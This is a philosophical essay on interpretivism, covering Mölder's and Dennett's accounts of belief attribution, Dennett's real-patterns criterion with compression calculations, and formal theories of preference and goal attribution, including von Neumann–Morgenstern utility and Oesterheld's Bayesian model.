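The philosopher Bruno Mölder defends a version of interpretivism that does not rely on an ideal interpreter. His book *Mind Ascribed* (2010) argues that people have the mental states that are *canonically ascribable* to them, and *Mind Re-ascribed* (Mölder, 2018) answers its critics. Roughly, an ascription (his word for an attribution) is canonical if it makes good overall sense of a person's behaviour, surroundings, background and other mental states, and nothing would require revising it. He thinks ordinary people's ascriptions often meet this standard.

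One critic, Henry Jackman, asked why the standard should not be the ascription that coheres best with complete evidence. Mölder replied that nobody has complete evidence or could work out perfect coherence, so we would match the ideal only by luck and would never know when we had. Jackman himself had found a stronger objection, which is that there is no full set of rules for weighing the evidence, so there may be no fact about what an ideal interpreter would conclude. If our beliefs depended on her conclusions, there might be no fact about what we believe either.

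Another critic, Sören Häggqvist, asked how a person's other mental states can be evidence when they too are products of interpretation. Mölder answers that each can serve as evidence when another is in question, much as the answers in a crossword check one another. That is reasonable as long as some evidence comes from outside this network of mental states, and his account allows for that. The rabbit in the grass is still difficult for his account unless the relevant evidence includes what the walker would have said to the hunter.

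### The objection from irrationality

Dennett and Davidson both assume that people are largely rational, but people often make mistakes. In "Dennett on Intentional Systems" (1981), Stephen Stich gave the example of a boy selling lemonade at twelve cents a glass. A customer hands him a quarter and gets eleven cents back instead of thirteen. The boy seems to know the price, the value of the coin and how to subtract, yet he also seems to believe that he gave the right change. A perfectly rational seller could not hold all those beliefs at once, so Dennett's method seems unable to describe him.

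Dennett replied in "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981) that we can still predict much of what the boy will do by assuming that he is rational. When the customer points out the error, we expect the boy to be surprised, because he thought the change was right, and to hand over two more cents, because he does not want to cheat anyone. The method fails only for the slip itself. Dennett thought that no list of beliefs and desires would make complete sense of the slip, and that to explain it we have to look at how the boy's brain does arithmetic.

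In his 1971 paper, Dennett had already considered building a permitted amount of error into the theory of belief. He compared this to finding that weak chess players make three illegal moves per game without noticing, and concluding that the rules of their game allow three illegal moves. He said this conclusion confuses the rules the players are trying to follow with the violations that go unnoticed. Likewise, people who contradict themselves cannot defend themselves by saying everyone is allowed a few contradictions.

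This answers Stich's example well, because the boy's mistake is an exception among many sensible beliefs. It works less well for regular, predictable errors. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. Dennett predicts that a man trained to press the button under the longer picture will still fall for the illusion, and calls this a prediction from the intentional stance. But we know that the line will look longer from experience of how human eyes work, and couldn't work it out by asking what it would be rational to believe. So everyday attribution already combines the assumption of rationality with knowledge of people's particular weaknesses.

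Mölder goes further and drops the requirement of rationality. An interpreter needs connections that lead from the evidence to a person's mental states, and Mölder sees no reason why these must be rational. If we know about someone's delusion, we can use it to work out what else they believe. This describes our practice better than Dennett's stricter version does, but it relies more on the evidence for each oddity. Without that evidence, an interpreter could make any belief fit any behaviour by inventing a suitable delusion.

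### Attributors who follow different norms

Curry (2020) argues in *Interpretivism and norms* that two people who disagree about what someone believes may both be right. In Curry's example, a parishioner attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but says at bible study that she is not so sure about the resurrection. Her deacon says she does not believe in it. Her priest, who thinks that taking a thoughtful part in the life of the church is the surest sign of belief, says she does. The deacon and the priest agree about everything she does, thinks and feels.

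Curry notes that earlier interpretivists each relied on one standard for settling such disputes. For Davidson, the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person most intelligible as a rational agent. For Dennett, it is the one most useful for predicting her behaviour. Curry takes Mölder's standard to be how competent members of the community would describe her. But people also attribute beliefs to pass judgement, influence one another's behaviour and manage reputations. Curry also cites evidence that people's models of belief vary between and within cultures. For example, people in collectivist cultures are less likely than those in individualist ones to attribute abnormal beliefs to their compatriots.

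Curry concludes that interpretivists must either stop saying that norms of interpretation determine what people believe or allow different norms to determine it in different contexts. He prefers the first option. On his view, which adapts an idea of Schwitzgebel's, an attribution is true if the person's dispositions match the attributor's own model of the belief. The parishioner therefore believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model but not the deacon's, just as the same raspberry may be dull red to a human and vivid to a black bear. The deacon could still be wrong, but only if he misjudged her dispositions or how well they match his model.

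The evidence shows that people use different models, but not that the models are equally good, and some of it suggests that they are not. Curry cites research showing that people model the beliefs of outsiders more crudely than those of their own group, and it is more natural to call the cruder models worse than to call them true for those who use them. He also grants that if the priest and the deacon described the parishioner's attitude in detail, they might agree that it was sceptical but reverent. Their dispute would then be about how much the phrase "believes in the resurrection" covers, like a dispute about whether the picnickers' rock is a table. Most attributions leave less room for such disputes; for example, nobody with a sensible model of wanting could say that the woman who gets up to close the window wants it open.

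Mölder's view of the role of norms is closer to Curry's than Curry suggests. Mölder says that his standard merely sorts ascriptions into those that fix a person's mental states and those that do not, and that his principles bind only people who want to ascribe mental states. According to Curry, however, Mölder treats a clash between ascriptions as a reason to look for further revisions. Mölder does not conclude that the priest and the deacon are both right.

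### Who interprets the interpreter?

Attributing a want to someone is itself a mental act. If the woman's want consisted in her colleague's attributing it to her, then the colleague's judgement would have to consist in a third person's attributing it to the colleague, and so on without end. If the series stopped at someone, that person's mind would not depend on interpretation, and the theory would be false of that person. The theory also seems to imply that a castaway whom nobody is watching has no beliefs.

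Interpretivists usually reply that a person needs only to be interpretable. Slors (2015), in *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions*, explains this using Dennett's test. Behaviour is interpretable in terms of certain mental states when attributing them would yield fruitful new predictions or connect the behaviour with other things the person does. Whether the attribution would do this is an objective matter even if nobody makes it, just as a sugar cube is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water.

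This stops the regress of interpreters. The castaway has beliefs because someone could interpret her, and the first creature with beliefs did not need a second one to interpret it. Davidson cannot give this reply because, according to Byrne, he argued in 1992 that nobody could meet all the conditions for being interpretable without actually being interpreted. Two people could interpret each other, which would avoid an endless chain of interpreters. But as Byrne points out, there then seems to be no answer to what a man means by "chair" if nobody ever overhears him say it. Davidson cannot reply that an interpreter would have understood him, because that would make actual interpreters unnecessary.

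Appealing to interpretability does not remove the circularity that Byrne noticed, because "interpretable" still means that someone could correctly judge the person to have certain beliefs. Mölder avoids a circular definition of "belief" by leaving its meaning to ordinary usage and trying to say only what it takes to *have* a mental state. But his account assumes that words already have meanings, and Slors quotes him as admitting that the account would be circular if those meanings depended on mental states. Mölder leaves the theory of meaning to others, so his account still relies on the kind of unexplained assumption that Dennett described as a loan.

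Slors's own version comes closer to avoiding the circularity. To say that John believes that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands is to predict what he would do in a range of situations. For example, he would say "Amsterdam" if someone asked him what the capital is, or point to it on a map. Whether these predictions are true does not depend on an interpreter. But John would say "Amsterdam" only if he wanted to give an honest answer, so it is hard to state the predictions without mentioning his other mental states. Mölder adds that the interpreter is not essential, because the facts about what John would do determine what he believes, and she only draws attention to them.

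Mölder intends this as an objection, but an interpretivist could accept it. We can ask how well a map fits a coastline without asking whether anybody has read the map. Similarly, we could ask how well a set of beliefs and desires fits a person's actual and possible behaviour without mentioning anyone's judgement, and treat the ideal interpreter as a vivid way to describe a good fit. Byrne would not count this view as interpretivism, since he thinks interpretivism needs the interpreter. The view keeps the claim that what a person believes depends on how well an interpretation fits, but its defenders have to explain what a good fit is without relying on an interpreter to recognise one.

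## What makes an attribution true

To say that an interpretation fits someone, we need a measure of fit that does not depend on anybody's judgement. Dennett (1991) proposed one in *Real Patterns*. Roughly, a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than listing them item by item. If beliefs and desires are such patterns, "she wants the window shut" is true because of a regularity in what the woman does, whether or not her colleague notices it.

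Dennett had long compared beliefs with centres of gravity, and critics had attacked the comparison from opposite sides. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were only useful fictions, since the Earth and the Moon do not really attract each other as two points. Fred Dretske thought they were real, because the forces on all the Moon's parts add up to a single force acting through a point. Dennett replied by inventing his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, and if abstract points exist, it exists too. But nobody can predict anything interesting from its position, whereas someone who knows a lorry's centre of gravity can work out how far the lorry can lean before it falls over.

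So Dennett sets aside whether abstract objects exist and asks which are worth using. For beliefs, the question is whether they are more like centres of gravity or the sock centre.

### Bars and noise

Dennett's main example is a set of six small pictures, which he calls frames. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed alternating runs of ten black dots and ten white ones to make five black bars, a pattern Dennett calls *bar code*, while random noise interfered with the printing. Frame D is almost perfect, frames A and C have 25 per cent noise, and frame F has so much noise that nobody can see any bars.

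To decide whether bar code is really there, Dennett considers how to send a frame to someone else. The sender could list every dot in order. This list, the *bit map*, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. The sender could instead describe the bars and list the exceptions, such as dots 57 and 88. For frame D, the second message is much shorter. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

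He does not calculate the savings, but information theory provides a formula. Suppose that noise flips each dot with probability p, independently of the others. The most efficient code for recording which dots are exceptions then uses an average of H(p) bits per dot, where H is the *binary entropy*:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For 900 dots, the total is about 900 × H(p). The table compares this with the total for listing each exception by its position, which takes ten bits per exception. The figures come from the formula, not from Dennett.

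| Dots flipped | Exceptions expected | Bits with the best code | Bits if each exception is named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 90 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 2,250 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 4,500 |

The sender also has to describe the bars, which might take another 50 bits. At 25 per cent noise the message would then be 780 bits long. That is only about an eighth shorter than the bit map, but it is enough for bar code to remain a real pattern. With those 50 bits included, the saving disappears at about 36 per cent noise. At 50 per cent the pattern itself is gone, because each dot is as likely to break it as to follow it.

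The last column shows that listing exceptions, as Dennett does for frame D, would not compress the noisier frames. At 10 per cent noise the list is already as long as the bit map, although the bars are easy to see. His criterion avoids this problem because it requires only that *some* shorter description exists.

People can fail to see a pattern that passes this test. If someone rewrote a frame as a string of letters and digits, the bars would be just as real, but hardly anyone would spot them. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game at a glance, but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Novices find both boards equally hard. Dennett still thinks a pattern is by definition something an observer could recognise, though perhaps only a creature with other senses or interests.

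He also treats each frame as part of a much larger body of data, so a real pattern should help us predict dots we have not seen. A natural way to apply this to a single belief is to ask whether leaving it out would make the whole interpretation longer or its predictions worse. For beliefs like the one about Byrne's forgotten rabbit, the data must include what the person would have done as well as what she did.

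### Gliders in the Game of Life

To get from dots to beliefs, Dennett uses the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. Time advances in ticks, and each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on:

- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell will be on.
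- Otherwise, the cell will be off.

This rule is the whole physics of the Life world. We can predict everything that will happen with certainty by applying it cell by cell.

Cells never move, but a certain group of five "on" cells, called a *glider*, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four ticks. If nothing is in its way, it will be 100 cells further along after 400 ticks. Computing this from the rule on a thousand-by-thousand grid would take 400 million cell updates. Other patterns, called *eaters*, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair themselves. Descriptions in terms of gliders and eaters need qualifications such as "usually", because stray debris can break either.

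Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of such parts could run any computer program, including one that plays chess against itself. William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine of this sort would need about ten trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and anyone far enough away to see it all would see only a haze. But someone who knew which groups of cells stood for which chess moves could predict what the haze would do next by working out White's best move. This prediction again uses the intentional stance, and it replaces a calculation over trillions of cells and hundreds of thousands of ticks. It could fail if the program played badly or debris damaged the machine.

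A glider in Conway's Game of Life is a pattern in the cells, not an extra ingredient added to them. A person who described only the individual cells would miss a regularity that makes prediction far easier. Dennett thinks the same is true of people, such as a man who ducks when somebody throws a brick at him.

In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman accepts the general idea but warns that the Game of Life is misleading in some ways. A glider shows up in only one kind of data, the states of the cells, whereas the things that science studies usually show up in several. For example, skeptics such as Henri Poincaré accepted atoms after very different experiments had given matching counts of them. Beliefs and desires can also show up in several kinds of data. The woman's desire to have the window shut can show in what she says, where she looks and what she does. Ladyman also points out that the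 patterns in science usually leave out detail. The pressure of a gas does not determine the position of each molecule, and wanting the window shut does not determine which hand the woman uses. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) agrees that real patterns only partly explain how descriptions at different scales fit together, and looks for the rest of the explanation in mathematical structure.

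### Five grades of realism

Dennett places himself among five philosophers who differ over how real beliefs are, and so over why attributing them predicts behaviour so well.

Fodor has the strongest view, which Dennett calls "industrial-strength Realism". Fodor thinks the rough pattern in people's behaviour is real only because there is a cleaner pattern in their brains, overlaid with noise, just as a program with perfect bars lay behind the frames. Dennett made a second set of frames to show that the bars could arise in another way. He scattered black dots most densely around five centres, then repeatedly picked three dots in a column and gave all three the colour that most of them had. This produced fairly sharp edges that were not in the original scatter. He and Paul Churchland think language sharpens beliefs in a similar way, because words are discrete and make blurry states of mind look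 definite. The example does not refute Fodor, but it shows that sharp edges in our descriptions do not prove that there are sharp edges in the brain.

Churchland is nonetheless an eliminativist. He expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than the one we describe with "belief" and "desire" that people will give up those words, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett agrees that a more detailed description of the brain would predict more, but he thinks few people will want to switch if it is nearly as cumbersome as a bit map.

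At the other extreme, Richard Rorty holds that the pattern depends entirely on the observer. He might say that belief talk seems successful only because its users encourage one another. Dennett answers that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart represents the coast accurately. Astrologers also share an elaborate system and encourage one another, but nobody has got rich by betting on their predictions.

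Davidson and Dennett take a middle position. Both think beliefs are real because the pattern in behaviour is real, but they disagree about what follows when two interpretations fit the same person. Davidson thinks the choice between them is harmless, just as 32°F and 0°C describe the same temperature. Dennett thinks two good interpretations can conflict.

### Two interpretations of one person

Dennett first imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the dots in a noisy frame. Jones bets on bar code and allows for many errors. Brown has found order in what Jones considers noise, so he uses a more complicated rule and makes fewer errors. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with less effort, and that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion. Both patterns are real by Dennett's criterion, and so far they do not conflict, since Brown's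 is a more detailed version of Jones's.

Brown and Jones come into conflict when they interpret the same woman, Ella. Their interpretations are broadly similar but sometimes predict different actions. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones disagrees. On another occasion, Brown is wrong about whether she will order steak or lobster. Suppose that over the years both do much better than chance and there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, so neither can use his failures to improve. Dennett says that no deeper fact would then make one interpretation the true account of Ella's beliefs. They would also disagree about which parts of her behaviour are noise.

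If Ella does kill herself, Dennett grants that the evidence in her last moments would favour Brown, but he does not think this shows that Brown was right all along. Someone with enough detail might have predicted her death earlier, but only by switching to the design or physical stance and using details that both interpreters had ignored to make prediction practical. Dennett still thinks that some failures can defeat an interpretation. Someone could insist that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates and so did not believe the gun was loaded, then invent a fantasy to explain that mistake, and so on. Each new excuse makes the interpretation longer, until it no longer compresses anything.

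Two conflicting interpretations of Ella can therefore both pass Dennett's test, and there may still be more to find out about her. Suppose that every question about her has two possible answers, that Brown and Jones are each right 90 per cent of the time, and that they disagree 10 per cent of the time. They are then right about 94 per cent of the time when they agree, and each is right in half of their disagreements. A third person who knew both interpretations could bet heavily when they agreed and lightly when they did not, so neither interpretation contains everything there is to know about Ella at this level. This wouldn't show that Brown or Jones had described her real beliefs, but it might suggest that she had no settled belief on the questions that divide them.

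### The choice of language

One objection to Dennett's criterion is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, which would make reality depend on our vocabulary. For example, we could call frame F "F" and send one letter instead of 900 bits. Dennett replies that the naming system would have to cover all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the longest names would be as long as the bit map.

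But someone could still design a language with short names for a few favourite frames and longer names for the rest. The standard answer is that any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in any other, given a translator. The shortest descriptions of the same data in two languages therefore differ in length by at most the length of a translator, which is the same for all data. This difference could be negligible for a lifetime of behaviour but larger than the saving for 900 dots. A rigged language also saves nothing if we count the length of its dictionary, because the dictionary has to contain frame F.

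A further difficulty is that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every set of data. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, therefore compares particular descriptions by adding the length of a rule to the length of the corrections it needs. His example is the string 0110111001101110, and he counts one bit for each error and nothing for the instruction to repeat. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 bits plus 10 for errors, or 12 in total. Repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 plus 2, or 10, and copying out the string takes 16, so the second rule gives the shortest of these descriptions. Repeating 01101110 twice, which he does not list, takes only 8 bits because it reproduces the string without errors. Such a comparison can show that one interpretation is better than another, but not that it is the best.

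### Too many patterns

In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that nothing separates real patterns from bogus ones, so if any pattern is real, all are. He starts from the idea that any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder. Scientists regularly find several patterns in the same measurements. Sea-height data, for example, show a bulge at the equator due to the Earth's rotation, large hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and local differences due to tides and winds. Data that one study treats as noise may also be evidence in another. Astronomers studying starlight had ignored the marks that ozone leaves in their records, but Elizabeth Griffin later used those marks to study how ozone levels had changed.

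Most of the patterns that this subtraction allows would fail Dennett's test. A frame chosen at random would differ from frame D at about half its dots, so describing frame D as that frame plus corrections would not make the description shorter. McAllister replies that compression depends on the noise, which may have nothing to do with what caused the pattern. Suppose a real cause produces a pattern that compresses some data well. By changing the *other* causes, we could produce data that a bogus pattern compresses better, even though the original cause is still operating.

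This is a strong objection to using compression to find causes. It also applies to desires, because a woman who wants the window shut but is too polite to say so may behave just like someone who does not care. An interpretation of her whole life would probably include the desire, but one based on a single afternoon would not.

McAllister is less convincing about prediction. He argues that when a pattern fails to predict new data, this means only that the new data contain more noise relative to the pattern, and that any limit on acceptable noise is arbitrary. But Dennett's test is whether bets based on the pattern do better than chance, and that limit isn't set by convention.

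Ladyman and his co-author Don Ross had already tried to reduce the number of real patterns. Their 2007 definition, which McAllister quotes, requires a real pattern to meet three conditions:

1. It supports predictions beyond the data in which someone first found it.
2. Encoding data with it takes less *logical depth* than the bit map does. Logical depth is roughly the amount of computing needed to recover the data from a compressed description.
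3. No physically possible device could make the same predictions from another real pattern with less logical depth.

McAllister objects that the third condition assumes current physics and leaves only one real pattern in any set of data. Interpretivists can accept the first point, since they take physics for granted. The second would be serious, because it would rule out most of the patterns in the sea. But as worded, the condition seems to exclude a pattern only when a more efficient one makes the same predictions. The bulge at the equator doesn't exclude the tides, because nobody can predict tides from it. Beliefs would also meet the condition unless a more efficient description predicts what people do. Suñé and Martínez (2021), in *Real Patterns and Indispensability*, offer a simpler criterion based on the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another.

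In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen (2024) thinks that critics who invent perverse patterns have misunderstood the definition, because it was never meant to separate worthwhile patterns from silly ones. This fits Dennett, who called the lost sock centre useless rather than nonexistent. But deciding whether an attribution is true requires a stricter test.

*Really Real Patterns* (Millhouse, 2022) provides a test based on how complex the interpretation has to be. If a system really has a pattern, a short program can work out the interpretation from the system's physical states. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex the interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern probably is. Suppose someone claims that an ordinary patch of cells in the Game of Life is playing chess, but needs a separate entry for every tick to say which move the cells represent. The list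 of entries would contain the whole game, and the cells would contribute nothing. For the real chess machine, one fairly short scheme would work for every move. By this test, an attribution can be false even when someone has found a way to make it fit.

### Whether a useful pattern is a true one

Predictive success does not make a theory true. Dennett himself mentions simplifications that scientists find useful, such as Newton's mechanics, single genes "for" particular traits, and markets of perfectly informed, selfish traders. Fictionalists can say that beliefs are just another useful simplification.

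One reply is that a simplification is false only if it leaves out the noise. "Frame A is bar code" is false if it means that every dot follows the pattern, but "frame A is bar code with 25 per cent noise" is true. The claim about traders is false because it means that they are perfect. But when the colleague says that the woman wants the window shut, she allows that the woman may sometimes be too tired or distracted to get up and close it.

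Dennett also argues that patterns that support predictions have effects we can test. A sign saying "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people who see it in New York will believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the lettering would affect the crowd less than changing what the sign means to its readers. We can test beliefs as we test any other cause, by varying what people believe and seeing whether they act differently.

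Dennett says that how much noise to accept in return for a simpler description depends on our purposes. Gładziejewski instead looks for an answer in *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and adjusts its model of the world to reduce the errors. This resembles sending a frame as a rule plus exceptions, and the theory's mathematics sets the balance between a simple model and an accurate one. But he concedes that practical needs still affect this balance, because evolution and learning have shaped the kinds of model a brain can use.

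On his version, the patterns are in the perceiver's own sensory signals. He accepts that a brain in a vat that received your signals would find the same patterns, and that the doors in its world would be as real as yours. If the same is true of other people's desires, a perfect hallucination of the woman at the window would contain a desire as real as hers. Dennett's original version avoids this result because the pattern is in what the woman herself does.

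## What it is to attribute a preference

Preferences are comparative, and comparisons show up in choices, so economists and philosophers have studied preferences more exactly than most other mental states. Their results show how much an interpreter can learn from someone's actions about what she wants.

### Three readings of "prefers"

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of the consumer that did not mention the mind. He took choice as basic and added one restriction, that someone who picks one batch of goods over another does not also pick the second over the first. Economists came to call this approach *revealed preference*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives its simplest form, in which a preference is a pattern of choice: X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y.

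The encyclopedia also describes a counterexample to this definition, a dinner guest named Erna. Offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, she politely takes nothing. If there is also an orange, she takes the apple. By the definition, the apple is at least as good as nothing and nothing is at least as good as the apple, so the definition wrongly counts Erna as indifferent between them. She likes apples but doesn't want to take the last piece of fruit. An economist can repair the theory by treating "the last apple" and "an apple" as different options, but he has to know something about what Erna cares about to know that this difference matters and the colour of the basket does not.

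The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a mental reading, on which a preference is an evaluation that ranks one option above another, all things considered, and a choice is an action that may result from it. Mentalists point out that people have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery. A behaviourist can reply that we could ask them, and that their answers are behaviour too. But an answer is useful here only if it reports which prize the speaker would like, and to treat it as a report is to talk about the speaker's mind again. Mentalists also distinguish people, and perhaps the higher animals, from machines, plants and institutions, which they think can behave as if they had preferences without having any.

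In *Preferences*, Guala rejects both readings. He thinks a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, and that very different mechanisms can produce it. In his example, Tony fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time his stomach turned, the second time he remembered the illness and thought it over, and by the third time refusing had become a habit. On all three occasions, it is correct to say that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza.

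Guala's best example involves preferences that go round in a circle. A shopper compares three cars on comfort, speed and price, and to save effort always picks the car that wins on two of the three. She can end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A hiring committee can do the same although each member has a consistent ranking:

| Member | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | Smith, Jones, Brown |
| 2 | Brown, Smith, Jones |
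| 3 | Jones, Brown, Smith |

If the committee votes on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. This circle results from the voting rules, whereas the shopper's has a psychological explanation. Presenting the options differently might therefore help the shopper, but the committee needs a new voting procedure.

Guala also attributes preferences to mice and hermit crabs, because their behaviour changes systematically with the disadvantages of their options. Crabs that receive electric shocks, for example, are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. By contrast, he says the theory of choice could not explain a cocaine habit that no change in price would affect.

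Functionalists would agree with nearly all of this and call all these preferences mental. Guala answers that no single science explains people, committees and crabs, so calling them all mental would serve no purpose. This is partly a dispute about the word "mental". His account suits the interpretive view well, because it makes "preference" a higher-level concept that groups different mechanisms. But the mentalists' point about lottery prizes still applies to his account. Someone's preference for one prize over another shows in what she hopes for and whether she is relieved when the draw is over, so an account based on dispositions has to include more than dispositions to choose.

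### From choices to numbers

Economists often describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that a person prefers. If she only ranks the outcomes, any numbers in the right order will do. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more informative numbers from choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They required her preferences to meet these conditions:

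1. *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B for her, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Continuity.* If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B.
4. *Independence.* If she prefers A to B, she also prefers any given chance of A to the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the lottery is the same.

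If she meets all four, there is a utility function u such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The expected utility of a lottery that gives outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is:

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Suppose she prefers tea to water and water to nothing. We can set u(tea) at 1 and u(nothing) at 0. If she is indifferent between a glass of water and a 70 per cent chance of tea with a 30 per cent chance of nothing, then u(water) must be 0.7. The values 70, 55 and 20 for tea, water and nothing would represent her preferences equally well, since 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55. The theorem fixes the function only up to a choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales. We can therefore say that the step from nothing to water is bigger for her than the step from water to tea, but not that she likes tea twice as much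 as anything else.

The theorem is no evidence that the woman has a utility function in her head and consults it, because its only input is her choices. It would produce the same numbers whether she worked out expected utilities, followed a few rules of thumb that happened to satisfy the conditions, or looked up each choice in an enormous memorised list. Theorems of this kind also exist for rival theories. Guala notes that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky included one in their original paper on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and losses count for more. Neuroscientists could provide evidence for utility in the head by finding a quantity in the brain that behaves like it.

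A utility function could still be a real pattern in Dennett's sense. A few numbers can summarise many choices and predict new ones even if, like a centre of gravity, they don't correspond to any part of the system they describe.

Real people do not always meet the conditions. The encyclopedia describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. Someone who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between each cup and the next, but she may clearly prefer the cup with no sugar to the one with 999 grains, which breaks transitivity. Davidson thought transitivity was part of what "preferred to" means, as it is part of what "longer than" means, and that an interpreter must therefore try to find transitive preferences in people. The coffee example suggests that this is too strict, since we can easily understand what she likes. A modified rule describes her well.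 Under this rule, she prefers A to B only when u(A) − u(B) is larger than some threshold, so differences too small to notice don't count.

### Why choices do not fix beliefs and desires separately

The lotteries above had known probabilities. Outside the laboratory, an interpreter has to work out both what someone thinks is likely and what she wants, and each answer depends on the other, as with the man standing under a tree.

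Suppose a ticket pays a prize if it rains tomorrow, and the woman treats the ticket as worth 1 unit of utility. She may think the chance of rain is 0.5 and value the prize at 2, or think the chance is 0.25 and value the prize at 4. The ticket is worth 1 to her either way, so we can't tell from that value alone which probability and utility she has.

More choices help the interpreter. Ramsey's method begins with an event that does not matter to her in itself, such as a coin toss. If she doesn't care which side carries the better prize, she must think both sides equally likely. The interpreter can then use the coin to measure how much she values various prizes, and use those values to measure how confident she is of rain.

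This works only if a prize is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Suppose that, on one interpretation, she gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each. On a rival interpretation, she gives rain a probability of 0.25, but values every prize twice as much in the rain and two-thirds as much in the dry as she does on the first. Since 0.25 × 2 and 0.75 × ⅔ both equal 0.5, the two interpretations assign the same value to every bet on the weather. The rival interpretation is somewhat plausible when the prizes are umbrellas but seems contrived when they are cash. It seems contrived because of what we think people are like, and no bet on the weather would show it to be false.

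These two interpretations at least make the same predictions about bets. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers a harder case, in which an agent's behaviour doesn't settle how it believes its whole environment works. Two interpretations of such an agent may fit everything observed so far but predict different actions when circumstances change, so the paper examines what range of actions an observer should be prepared for.

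### Attributing goals to a physical structure

All these methods start with a person who makes choices, but Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, starts with a physical world. He models it as a cellular automaton, a generalised version of the Game of Life, and defines a "structure" as any finite set of cells in a particular state. The model doesn't identify which structures are agents, so he needs a rule for determining to what degree any structure has any given goal.

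He asks us to imagine finding a very odd organism. We could put it in different surroundings and see what it does to them. If it increases some quantity in all of them, this quantity looks like its goal. But we would not say that an organism wants to increase entropy (roughly, physical disorder), since entropy increases nearly everywhere with or without it. We would also be suspicious of a very complicated goal that happened to fit the organism perfectly.

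Oesterheld captures these intuitions with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Leaving out the time at which the structure exists, which he also records, the probability of a utility function u given a structure s is:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(u) is the prior, meaning how plausible the goal is before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests giving simpler goals a higher prior. P(s | u) is the likelihood, the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this structure. If thousands of other structures would serve the purpose equally well, they share the probability, so each gets very little. Dividing by P(s) makes the results for all goals add up to 1.

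The chooser need not have existed. Oesterheld introduces one because he thinks a purely physical world contains no "true intentions" that u could be a hypothesis about. He therefore treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "somebody who chose this structure had u as a goal", which at least describes how the structure could have come about.

Take a bacterium that swims towards sugar, and suppose there are only three hypotheses. These numbers are invented to show how the formula works and do not come from Oesterheld:

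| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to everything | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |
| Wants to raise entropy | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
| Wants to reach sugar | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0040 | 0.83 |

The sugar hypothesis has the lowest prior but by far the highest posterior, because someone who wanted a thing that reaches sugar would be twenty times more likely to choose a bacterium with sugar receptors and a working tail. Almost anything else would raise entropy too, so a chooser who cared about entropy would have no special reason to pick the bacterium. The result depends heavily on the priors. If the sugar hypothesis had a prior of only 0.02 and the other 0.18 went to the indifference hypothesis, its posterior would be about 0.29.

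Oesterheld then defines the structure's welfare as a weighted sum over all utility functions, where h is the whole history of the world:

U(s) = Σ P(u | s) × u(h)

Suppose that the sugar-seeking function is 1 if the bacterium reaches sugar and 0 if it does not, and that the other two functions have the same value in both cases. Reaching sugar then raises the bacterium's welfare by 0.83. (Whether this should matter to anyone morally is a separate question.)

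This quantity looks like expected utility, a term we normally use when we are unsure about an actual utility. Oesterheld says there is no actual utility here, because "the structure itself is all there exists". So 0.83 measures how well the sugar interpretation suits the bacterium compared with the others, not the probability that the bacterium really wants sugar.

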